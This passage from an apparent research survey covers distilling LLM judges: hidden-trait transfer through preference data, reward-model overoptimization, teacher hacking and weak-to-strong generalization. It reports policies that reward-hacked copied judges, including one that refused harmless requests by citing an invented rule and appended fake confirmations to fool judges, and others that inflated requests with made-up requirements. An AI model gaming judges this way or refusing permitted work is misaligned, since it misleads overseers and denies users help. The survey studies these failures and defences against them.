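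Here the labels recorded which model had written each answer. In another part of the dataset, GPT-4.1 had judged answers from a pool of 23 models, and training on that part alone produced less than half of the full dataset's increase in giving way. Mixing answers from many models seems to have weakened the trait. Some of it still came through because a judge that picks the better answer will often pick the more capable model's, and more capable models in this study tended to give way more.

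### A large proprietary teacher and a small student

These results make it unlikely that a large proprietary teacher passes its quirks to a small, unrelated student through verdicts alone. The trait transferred most clearly when the judge was a copy of the student and the researchers could read its probabilities. Neither condition holds for a customer who buys written verdicts on real answers to train a student from another model family. However, no study here tested that case, and the largest judge Kim and Choi tried had 8 billion parameters.

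The risk is greater if the student and teacher share starting weights. Someone who uses a provider's fine-tuning service to train one model on the judgements of another of the provider's models may be using such a pair without knowing it, because providers rarely publish which models share starting weights. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are one such pair.

Choosing an unrelated student model does not protect against traits that pass through ordinary language. The teacher's verdicts could pass on such a trait if they consistently favoured answers that leaned towards it. In ordinary labelling, the builder keeps most pairs and the teacher judges them mainly on quality, so the effect should be much weaker than if someone deliberately selected pairs to produce it. The effect may grow if the builder keeps only the small share of pairs for which the teacher's preference is strongest. An archive from an unknown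 source is a greater worry, because someone could have chosen its contents for a hidden effect.

The most practical precaution is to control which models write the answers. If one model wrote nearly all the chosen answers and another nearly all the rejected ones, the student can learn any difference between them, and reading the data won't reveal the problem. Blank, Ying and colleagues suggest using models with similar levels of the unwanted trait, or having a judge select from a large pool.

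Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, can sometimes find a hidden trait before training. It searches for a written prompt that affects a model in much the same way as training on the dataset would. For the sycophantic and malicious selections, at least one of three searches usually produced a prompt that described the trait, while searches on random preference data almost always produced generic prompts. The researchers tested SALVE only on datasets built to contain a hidden trait, so how well it works on ordinary archives is unknown.

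SALVE also recovered animal preferences from number lists that had barely affected the students trained on them. When the researchers changed how they trained those students, the preferences appeared. A dataset that barely affects one student may therefore still affect another that is trained differently.

The type of fine-tuning may also matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the number-list effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, and Blank, Bhatia and colleagues also found the effect only with LoRA. But training all the weights is not a dependable safeguard for preference data. The LessWrong post *subliminal learning happens at every rank given the right...* reports that, with DPO on pairs chosen by logit-linear selection, transfer grew as the set of added weights became larger.

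## What happens when a model is optimised against the copied judge

Developers usually test a student judge on answers that other models wrote for ordinary purposes. When the judge then supplies the reward for training a policy, training shifts the policy's answers towards what the judge scores highly, and after a few hundred steps they may look nothing like the answers in the test. Shen and colleagues' student models that learned to submit nearly empty programs were easy to spot, but other cases are much harder because the scores look excellent.

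### Why an accurate judge can fail

Part of the problem is that some answers score well by luck. Suppose a judge's score is an answer's true quality plus a random error, with standard deviations of 1 for quality and 0.5 for the error. The answers with the highest scores tend to be good ones that also had a lucky error. If quality and error are both normally distributed, an answer's expected quality, measured from the average, is its score multiplied by 1² / (1² + 0.5²) = 0.8. An answer that scores 2.5 above average therefore has an expected quality only 2 above average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. This effect makes training less effective than the scores suggest, but a higher score still means a better answer on average.

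Random errors in the judge can't explain why quality sometimes falls while the score keeps rising. That happens only when the policy reaches kinds of answer on which the judge's errors are systematic. For example, if longer answers were always better in the judge's training data, the judge may prefer a 3,000-word answer over a good short one, even when the question is simple. Gao and colleagues call this extremal Goodhart, and think it caused most of the decline they measured.

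An ordinary test can easily miss such errors. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a phrase that makes the judge give full marks. A test on 700 answers has only a 7% chance of including one, and a single wrong score would hardly change the result. A reinforcement learning run can score more than a million answers, so the phrase would appear over 100 times even at the original rate, and each time training would make it more common.

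### How much optimisation a judge can take

To measure this, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because human labels would have cost too much. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller judges with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each small judge and scored the results with the large one. The study was about human feedback, but its setup is the same as copying a teacher's judgements.

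One method of optimisation was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* answers to a prompt and the small judge picks one. The researchers measured how far this moves the policy from its starting point by the KL divergence, which is the log-ratio used in DPO averaged over the policy's new answers. For best-of-*n* sampling, it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The large judge's score followed a simple formula:

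gain = *d* × (α − β × *d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence

Here α describes how fast the answers improve at first, and β describes how fast the small judge's errors offset that improvement. The table shows the pattern for the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Answers per prompt | KL divergence | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
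| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and the formula then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, *d* × (α − β × log *d*), but moved the policy much further for the same improvement, so a limit on KL divergence that suits one method doesn't suit the other.

Larger judges and judges trained on more labels withstood more optimisation. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs learned almost nothing. Training four times on the same pairs did not help, but training once on four times as many pairs did. A larger policy gained less because it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

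Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a policy can usefully move for a given number of labels. They had a reward model with 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The gain was roughly proportional to

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of labelled pairs and *K* is the limit on KL divergence. Once *K* is well above log *M*, more optimisation brings no further improvement and may do harm.

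Because of the logarithm, adding more labels helps only slowly. Going from 1,000 pairs to 1,000,000 doubles log *M*, from 6.9 to 13.8, but increases the attainable gain by only about 41%. Ten times as many labels raise the useful limit on KL divergence by at most about 2.3. The formula doesn't give the limit itself, which also depends on how well the labels for one prompt generalise to other prompts. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-*n* sampling and a related way of reweighting answers, but not full reinforcement learning.

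Training on preference pairs without a separate judge doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, with quality measured by win rates judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

### Policies trained against copies of gpt-oss-120b

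Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 judges to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's scores from 0 to 9, and tested whether judges that reason before scoring hold up better under optimisation than those that don't. They used the judges as rewards for GRPO training of three policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, with about 117,000 new prompts. The teacher, gpt-oss-120b, then scored the policies' answers to 1,000 other prompts. With a reasoning judge, a run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs, half of which ran only the judge.

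The judges had done very well in ordinary tests. Training on the teacher's scores raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the teacher from 0.42 to 0.88 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet every policy trained against a judge that scored without reasoning ended up severely reward hacking, whether the judge had 1.7 billion or 14 billion parameters. Most of these policies eventually got 9 out of 9 from the student judge, while the teacher's scores for them rose at first and then fell. With a larger judge, the teacher's scores started falling later and usually peaked higher.

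The teacher's scores for policies trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then climbed quickly and stayed high. These policies got the highest teacher scores in the study. But when the researchers read the Llama policy's answers, they found it refusing harmless requests, such as one for an essay on good habits. It cited an invented rule against the request, then added a confirmation that the refusal was correct, which looked as if it came from outside the answer. It did this consistently in the 100 or so answers they checked.

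The teacher gave these answers high scores, although it was already instructed to mark down any answer written to manipulate the score. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, without success.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. In the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and close behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored 39.1% on the harder technical prompts, which is also implausibly high, since a 70-billion-parameter model of the same Llama generation scored 8.2%.

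A judge that compared answers in pairs led to an even more deceptive policy. This 8-billion-parameter judge matched the teacher's choice on 94.8% of test pairs. The Llama policy trained against it scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts, almost level with o3 on both. Its answers restated the user's request with extra requirements that the answers met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own. The policies based on Qwen models did not score as highly on Arena-Hard when trained against the single-answer judges, so a good judge score can also depend on which tricks a policy finds.

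### What agreement with the teacher hides

The table compares the judges on their agreement with the teacher and on the results of training policies against them. Each judge scores one answer at a time.

| Student judge | Agreement with the teacher (alpha) | Teacher's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, taught the teacher's reasoning | 0.859 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, taught the teacher's reasoning | 0.893 | Rose to a high level |
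| 4B, reasons, but trained by reinforcement learning only | 0.851 | Reward hacking, stayed low |
| 8B, reasons, but trained by reinforcement learning only | 0.860 | Reward hacking, stayed low |
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the teacher's rubrics | 0.897 | Reward hacking, as without rubrics |

The 4-billion-parameter judge that learned the teacher's reasoning agrees with the teacher as well as the 8-billion-parameter judge that did not learn it. Policies trained against the smaller judge got high scores from both that judge and the teacher, while policies trained against the larger judge got high scores only from that judge. The same difference appears between the 4-billion-parameter judges trained with and without the reasoning, so size does not explain it.

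A likely reason is that a judge that learns the teacher's reasoning also learns its weaknesses, so a bad answer that the student scores highly tends to get a high score from the teacher too. The other judges reach similar verdicts on ordinary answers through different reasoning, and have weaknesses that the teacher doesn't share. If so, the more faithful copy is in one respect more dangerous, because the builder can no longer use the teacher to detect reward hacking. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that experiments of this kind do not capture the difference between what the large judge rewards and what people want.

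The rubrics were meant to pass on the teacher's standards without its reasoning. The teacher wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the 14-billion-parameter judge used it both in training and when scoring the policy. The rubrics gave the judge the highest agreement in the table, but policies trained against it still learned to exploit it.

Liu and colleagues also had the teacher reason at three lengths and trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on each.

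| Average length of the judge's reasoning | Agreement with the teacher (alpha) | Teacher's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 43 tokens | 0.799 | More severe reward hacking |
| 200 tokens | 0.860 | Better, especially for Qwen2.5-7B |
| 982 tokens | 0.893 | Highest on average |

Longer reasoning therefore produced policies that the teacher rated more highly, but those ratings don't show whether the answers were better for users. The paper reports the same agreement, 85.99 out of 100, for the judge with 200 tokens of reasoning and the 8-billion-parameter judge trained by reinforcement learning alone. This may be a coincidence or a copying error. The comparison between the two 4-billion-parameter judges does not depend on that figure.

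Policies trained against the smallest reasoning judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, peaked higher than those trained against its counterpart without reasoning, but they still got worse later.

### Teacher hacking

Even without a judge, a student can exploit its teacher's mistakes by learning to imitate the teacher. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues call this teacher hacking in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (2025). It occurs when a student gets closer to its teacher during training but further from what the teacher was meant to imitate.

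With real data, nobody can measure the second distance exactly, so the researchers used a third model, the oracle, as the standard of correctness:

1. The oracle, a T5 model with 3 billion parameters, wrote answers to real prompts for summarising, translating and following instructions.
2. The teacher and the student, both smaller T5 models, trained on some of these answers.
3. The student then trained to match the teacher's token probabilities on a larger set of prompts. The researchers measured its distance from both the teacher and the oracle on prompts it had not seen.

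When the student was trained on a fixed set of the teacher's answers, it kept moving closer to the teacher, but its distance from the oracle fell and then rose. It kept matching the teacher better on new prompts too, whereas in ordinary overfitting it would match the teacher well only on its training examples. A test of agreement with the teacher would therefore have shown steady progress.

The problem did not appear in the first one to three of the student's 50 passes through the data, or when the teacher or the student wrote new answers for each pass. If the number of teacher answers is limited, spreading them over more prompts is better than collecting several for each. If the prompts are fixed, two or three answers to each reduce the problem.

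A builder can look for teacher hacking without an oracle by plotting the student's distance from the teacher against training time, with both on logarithmic scales. In the researchers' experiments, healthy runs followed a straight line, and runs with teacher hacking departed from it. The models were small and old, but the warning applies to anyone who trains repeatedly on an archive of a teacher's answers.

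Training on the student's own new answers, known as on-policy distillation, is not always safe either. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the share of answers stuck in a repetitive loop rose from 16.8% to 48.4% during such training on mathematics problems. One answer repeated the sentence "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

The teacher did not correct the loops because it judges each token based on the text before it. After several repetitions, another one is the most predictable continuation, so the teacher gives it a high probability. When the researchers gave the teacher the beginning of a student's loop, it continued the loop in 93% of cases. The two models therefore agreed almost perfectly on some of the worst answers.

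Yu and colleagues reduced the problem by training only on the tokens where the two models disagreed most. They limited the effect of any one token to which the teacher gave a very low probability, and added tokens that the teacher rated as likely but the student rarely wrote. For a student that differed greatly from its teacher, accuracy rose from 6.9% with the standard method to about 20%, and the average answer shrank from 22,395 tokens to 7,294.

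The results probably differ because the tasks and models differ. Tiapkin and colleagues studied mostly short texts, with a student that had already learned from the oracle. A weak student writing long mathematical solutions has many more chances to get stuck in a loop.

The teacher's probabilities may also be a poor guide to correctness from the start. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) compared correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems. On some tasks, teachers gave the incorrect solution a higher probability more than half the time, and doubling the teacher's size lowered that rate by only a few percentage points.

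### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty reduces the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it had the same effect as stopping training early. The penalised policy did not move as far, but at any given distance its answers were no better than those of a policy trained without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on other training settings. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights, from 0.001 to 0.1, with the 14-billion-parameter judge that scored without reasoning, and the policy exploited the judge every time, so a builder shouldn't rely on the penalty alone.

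Early stopping works if the builder has a separate measure of quality that shows when the peak has passed. A step count from an earlier run is a poor substitute. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) found that a policy trained against a weak judge began to lose quality within a few hundred steps, but that the exact point varied greatly between runs. In some experiments, they had a stronger model score about 100 answers every 50 steps and stopped training when the average score clearly fell.

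This rule would not have stopped the runs with Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges, because the teacher's scores never fell. The warning sign was the sudden rise after 700 steps or more. A builder who sees a jump like that should pause training and read some of the answers.

### A second, unrelated judge

A second judge can detect reward hacking that exploits quirks of the first judge. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b detected such hacking against the student judges that had not learned its reasoning. A second judge is less useful against tricks that work on many models. GPT-4.1 came from a different developer than the Qwen3 judges, used different instructions and compared answers instead of scoring them, but the policies' answers still fooled it.

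However, OpenAI developed both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so the two models may share some weaknesses, and this was not a test of a fully unrelated judge. Newer judges may recognise these tricks, but a policy trained against a newer judge could find others. Liu and colleagues suggest combining several judges and training judges on deceptive answers, but tested neither idea.

An implausibly good result can be a sign that something is wrong with the judge's scores. This is the most likely explanation when a model with 8 billion parameters nearly matches a leading commercial model after training on those scores.

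### Fresh labels and written feedback

Labelling the policy's current answers deals with the cause more directly, because it trains the judge on the kinds of answer it now has to score. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If the builder splits training into *k* equal stages, and collects new labels and retrains the judge between stages, the final gain increases by β × *d* × log *k*. Going from one stage to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes that every stage works equally well. Fresh labels also do not remove the part of the problem that comes from luck.

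Ye and Benton tested a version of this that uses written feedback. Claude Opus models stood in for human experts, whose time would be scarce. In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and in the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety experiments. The most successful version worked as follows:

1. The expert wrote a detailed critique and a score for each of several thousand answers from the untrained policy.
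2. A student judge, based on the same model as the policy, learned to reproduce the critiques and scores.
3. The policy trained against this judge for a few hundred steps.
4. The expert judged a new batch of the policy's answers. The student judge trained on these, and the policy continued training with the updated judge.

For comparison, the researchers trained policies directly on the expert's scores, which took about 100,000 judgements. This raised the average score the expert gave by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans. The table shows how much of that improvement each method achieved and how many expert judgements it needed compared with direct training.

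| How the student judge used the expert's feedback | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all, except to decide when to stop | 8% | 39% |
| Through rubrics, revised between stages | Up to 35%, with a fiftieth of the judgements | About 35%, with a thirtieth |
| Fine-tuning on smaller batches of critiques | About 80%, with as few as a twentieth | 100%, with a tenth |
| Fine-tuning on larger batches of critiques | 100%, with a third | 100% |

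The written critiques were essential. A judge trained only on the scores, with as much data as the largest batches, agreed better with the expert after each update, but the policy began exploiting it again within 200 steps. Training on critiques alone worked as well as training on both critiques and scores. The score-only result fits Liu and colleagues' finding that judges trained on scores alone are easy to exploit.

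Fine-tuning on very small batches of critiques can make the judge worse. In the story task, a few critiques lowered the judge's agreement with the expert, and it took thousands to raise agreement well above the starting level. The smallest successful version for stories began with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 at each stage, which is little work for a model but a great deal for human experts.

Ye and Benton found it hard to repair a policy once it had begun exploiting a judge, but a builder can keep the updated judge and train a new policy from the beginning. In the story task, new policies trained against the second- and third-stage judges achieved the full improvement, while one trained against the first-stage judge did not. An ordinary test would have rated the three judges about the same, because they agreed with the expert about equally well on answers close to the untrained policy's.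 The later judges' advantage appeared only after several hundred steps of training.

The study covered two tasks, with only one or two runs of each method. It measured success by the expert model's scores, so a policy that had learned to deceive the expert would have looked successful, as the policies trained against Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges did. People would still need to read the stories and plans to check for this.

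If only the old teacher's archived labels remain, a current model can write the new critiques, but the judge then learns from two teachers whose standards may differ. Without a new teacher, the judge is safer to use for light optimisation, such as picking the best of a few answers, than for a long reinforcement learning run.

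## How far a student can exceed its teacher's feedback

Papers often report that a student surpassed its teacher, which can mean three different things. A student judge may give more accurate verdicts than the teacher, a student policy may write better answers than the teacher, or a student policy may write better answers than those in its training data, which often came from models much weaker than the teacher. For example, a policy trained on GPT-4's verdicts about Falcon's and LLaMA2's answers could write better answers than both of those models and still write far worse than GPT-4.

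### Outgrowing random mistakes

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability *P*, and random mistakes flip a fraction *e* of the labels. A then appears as the winner when people prefer A and the label survives, or when they prefer B and the label flips:

(1 − *e*) × *P* + *e* × (1 − *P*) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*) × *P*

If *e* is 0.2, an answer that people prefer 70% of the time wins 62% of the labels. The preferred answer still wins most of the labels as long as *e* is below one half, because 1 − 2*e* is then positive.

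The mistakes do make the difference harder to see. In this example, they shrink A's lead over an even split from 20 points to 12, or 0.6 times its original size. The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so seeing the smaller lead equally clearly takes about 2.8 times as many labels (1 / 0.6²). In general, the factor for close pairs is about 1 / (1 − 2*e*)².

| Labels flipped | Labels needed, compared with clean ones |
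|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

A teacher that is right on 80% of pairs can train a student that is right on more than 80%. Each pair usually has only one label, so the student has to average out the teacher's errors over similar pairs, which works only if it learns a general rule. A student that goes through a small set of labelled pairs many times can memorise the wrong labels along with the right ones.

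"Random" here means that the student can't predict the mistake from the text. The small Qwen3 judge repeated most of its mistakes in every run, but a student could still avoid copying them if they follow no rule it can learn.

Even when the student ranks answers correctly, its scores will be too close together. A 90% preference appears in the labels as 74%, so a Bradley–Terry student learns a score gap of about 1.0 instead of 2.2. The smaller gap doesn't change which answer scores highest, but a builder who sends uncertain cases back to the teacher will send too many.

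### Mistakes the student can learn

The argument fails when the teacher's mistakes follow a pattern, such as favouring longer answers. Suppose a tax rule changed after the teacher's training ended, and 250 of 1,000 pairs ask about it. The teacher prefers the outdated answer in 175 of these and makes 25 random mistakes in the rest, so its overall error rate is 20%. But the student can recognise the outdated rule, and *e* is 0.7 for those pairs, so with enough labels it learns to prefer the outdated answer every time.

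| Pairs | Number | Teacher is right on | Student is right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the changed tax rule | 250 | 75 | 0 |
| All others | 750 | 725 | 750 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 750 |

The student no longer makes any of the teacher's random mistakes, but it is still less accurate than the teacher. The outcome depends on whether the teacher's error rate *e* stays below one half in every group of pairs that the student can distinguish from the others, and the teacher's overall accuracy doesn't show that.

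*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) reaches a similar result for simple regression models. It divides a teacher's error into variance, which depends on the particular sample the teacher trained on, and bias, which is consistent across samples. If the teacher is poorly tuned and variance dominates, a suitable student's error can always fall faster than the teacher's as the amount of data grows. If bias dominates, this is possible only in some settings, and it is never possible if the teacher is optimally tuned.

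### Students larger than their teachers

In the best-known experiments on students that judge better than their teachers, the teacher is smaller than the student, the reverse of the usual arrangement. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) trained larger models from the GPT-4 family on labels produced by small models. The researchers used the small models as stand-ins for people because they wanted to know whether people could one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

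"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" measured success by the share of a performance gap that the student recovered. If the teacher scores 60% and the student would score 80% after training on correct labels, a student that scores 70% after training on the teacher's labels has recovered half of the gap.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students |
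| Chess puzzles | From near zero with the smallest teachers to over 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people preferred | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

Students beat their teachers on almost every task. They were scored against correct answers or human preferences, so the teachers' own preferences didn't affect the results. But the gains were smallest on the task most similar to training a student judge.

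When the two models differed greatly in size, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the labels once, because it began to learn the teacher's mistakes. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about five more points of the gap on the ChatGPT task, though finding the peak required human labels. Training the student first on the text of the answers, without verdicts, added 10 to 20 points. The two methods together brought the total recovered to 30–40% of the gap. A builder can try both with a student judge, since stopping early needs only a small human-labelled set and training on the answers first needs no labels.

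On the classification tasks, an extra term in the loss helped much more. It rewarded the student for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the recovered share rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method relies on the student having already learned a good deal about the task.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes such gains to differences in what the two models know, and uses the example of a 70% accurate teacher raising a 60% accurate student to 75%. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 42 questions out of 100 and exactly one is right on 46. To reach 75, the student must also get 33 of those 46 right. If both models were wrong about the same questions, the student could not gain in this way.

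Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied reward models built from small two-layer networks. They proved that a weak teacher's labels can bring out a feature that the student had only partly learned in pretraining, while leaving its other abilities intact. However, their theorem guarantees only that the student's error falls to the level of the teacher's, so it explains how the student learns the task efficiently but does not prove that the student outperforms the teacher.

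*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts earlier explanations of how a student can exceed its teacher into three kinds: the student has more capacity, has stronger limits on how closely it fits the labels, or stops training early. A small student of a large teacher lacks the extra capacity, but a builder can still limit how closely it fits the labels or stop its training early. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes why stopping early works in a simple network. The student learns the teacher's main patterns first, and training ends before the parts it would learn later have changed much.

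Smaller students may also copy more of their teacher's mistakes. In the 2023 experiments, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones did, although all were trained to imitate the teacher. The study didn't test students smaller than their teachers, so the trend may not extend to small judges. JudgeLM's apparent lead over GPT-4 disappeared when Huang and colleagues tested a different version of GPT-4. There is little other evidence that a small judge can be more accurate than a much larger teacher.

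Removing the teacher's mistakes before training is a more promising approach. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether each label is correct, and keeps only the labels predicted to be correct. Students trained on these labels matched, and sometimes outperformed, students trained on correct labels in tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games. The method needs an open-weight teacher, so it can't filter verdicts already collected from a closed model.

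### Learning from two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a student model can learn from the difference, or delta, between two answers even if it already writes better than both.

In their simplest experiment, they treated the number of bold section headings as if it were quality. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer.

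| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the number of headings in its examples. DPO pushed it in the direction of the difference between the paired answers and far beyond either one, until it turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO can likewise take a model beyond its examples in quality or in some useless habit, and the pairs don't determine where it stops.

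The researchers then removed from UltraFeedback any answers written by models about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better. They trained two Llama models on what was left and averaged their results on eight benchmarks.

| Model | Before | SFT on the chosen answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

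Copying the chosen answers seriously harmed performance, while learning to prefer them to worse ones helped slightly. More than half of the larger model's 0.6-point gain came from one test of following precise instructions. GPT-4 supplied the labels, so only the answers were weak, and the experiment doesn't show that a builder can do without a strong judge.

In the next experiment, Geng and colleagues used no judge. They assumed that a larger model's answers were better, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter model. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers instead lowered the average to 62.7, and training with the preferences reversed lowered it to 63.2. The improvement is small, but no training answer was better than what the model could already write.

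### What the strong judge had added

A larger test used the recipe for Tülu 3, a leading open model of its time. Its developers had collected answers to about 271,000 prompts from strong models with up to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o had scored them at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but replaced the answers. For each prompt, they paired an answer from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with one from the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and always labelled the larger model's answer as the better one.

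| Preference data | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B preferred to Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B preferred to Llama 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B preferred to Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen answers, with GPT-4o choosing | 62.9 |
| Tülu 3's original data | 63.0 |

Bias from a judge related to the teacher can't explain this result. Nearly all of the benchmarks are scored with answer keys or automatic checks. The exception is AlpacaEval 2, and without it, models trained on the best cheap dataset and on Tülu 3's original dataset both average 66.1.

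Qwen 3B was stronger than the starting model on the MATH benchmark, though, scoring 63.1 against 31.2, and the trained student reached only 42.6. The Llama pairs are a clearer example of a student exceeding its teacher. Llama 3B scored 75.7 on GSM8K, just below the starting model's 76.0, and training on its answers raised the student to 81.5.

GPT-4o's verdicts apparently added very little to the student's average score. They matched the size rule on 80.5% of the Qwen pairs, and the student trained on them did no better overall than the one trained with the size rule. It scored higher on truthfulness (62.4 against 57.7), but its AlpacaEval answers were about 200 characters longer, probably because GPT-4o tends to pick longer answers.

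The strong models' better answers hadn't helped much either. GPT-4o rated Tülu 3's chosen answers 4.44 out of 5 on average and Qwen 3B's 3.98. The researchers also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results generally improved as the gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Both Tülu 3's data and the best small-model pairs were already past that point. In this recipe, the judge mainly ensured that there was a gap, and choosing the larger model's answer did this nearly as well without a judge.

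The size rule doesn't always work. It can't choose between two answers from the same student, which are often the most useful ones to compare. Pairing Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one left the student worse than before training. During those runs, the student became less likely to write either answer, and the researchers suspect it was learning to avoid answers much better than its own.

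The rule of preferring the larger model's answer can also be consistently wrong. On a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), Qwen 3B scored 49.0, while the smaller Qwen 1.5B scored 77.7. Training the student to prefer the larger model's answers lowered its score from 87.7 to 62.3. Tülu 3's data also lowered it, to 68.7, so the size rule was not the only cause. Blank, Ying and colleagues found that similar pairs made OLMo-3-7B give way to users more often. A judge with safety among its criteria might have prevented some of this.

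Geng and colleagues also proved, for a simple classifier, that two weak teachers can improve a stronger student. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. Mistakes the two teachers share cancel out, and what remains points partly towards the truth. In a classifier with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least nine in ten randomly chosen pairs of teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy will improve a student with 80% accuracy. Training fails when the teachers' remaining mistakes line up with the student's own, and can fail if it goes on too long. Real teachers and students are not chosen at random, and models trained on similar text probably share more mistakes than the proof assumes.

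### Judges no larger than the student

A judge can improve a policy of its own size, or even a copy of itself, because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and makes two independent attempts. Both are right 36% of the time, and exactly one is right 48% of the time. If the model picks the right one in 70% of those cases, its selected answers are correct about 70% of the time (36% + 0.7 × 48%). Training on them can therefore make the model better than the version that judged them. The real gain is usually smaller because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so its attempts aren't fully independent.

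Constitutional AI worked in roughly this way, and people, rather than the AI judge, evaluated the result. Lee and colleagues later found that human judges can rate RLAIF as highly as training on human feedback, or higher, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards*.

Zhang and colleagues' own experiments tested whether a student can write better than a larger teacher. They avoided asking the teacher for verdicts, which they considered unreliable, and inferred judgements from its answers instead:

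1. The teacher answered each question many times. If more than 70% of its attempts gave the same final answer, that answer counted as correct.
2. The student trained by SFT on the teacher's solutions that reached this answer.
3. The student wrote 30 solutions to each question. A reward model learned to score the ones that reached the agreed answer above the others, and the teacher's correct solutions above the student's.
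4. The student trained by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores. It could not earn a positive reward if its final answer differed from the agreed one.

A majority vote over several of the teacher's answers gives the student better feedback than a single answer, provided the teacher usually gets the question right. On a yes-or-no question that the teacher gets right in 70% of attempts, a majority of five attempts is right 84% of the time. But if the teacher is right in only 40% of attempts, the majority is right 32% of the time, so voting makes the feedback worse.

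The table shows accuracy for a Llama student with 3 billion parameters and a teacher with 8 billion. The student did not train on GSM-Plus, the set of altered GSM8K problems.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM-Plus | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 81.0% | 68.2% | 39.9% |
| Student, examples in the prompt only | 72.5% | 45.5% | 29.6% |
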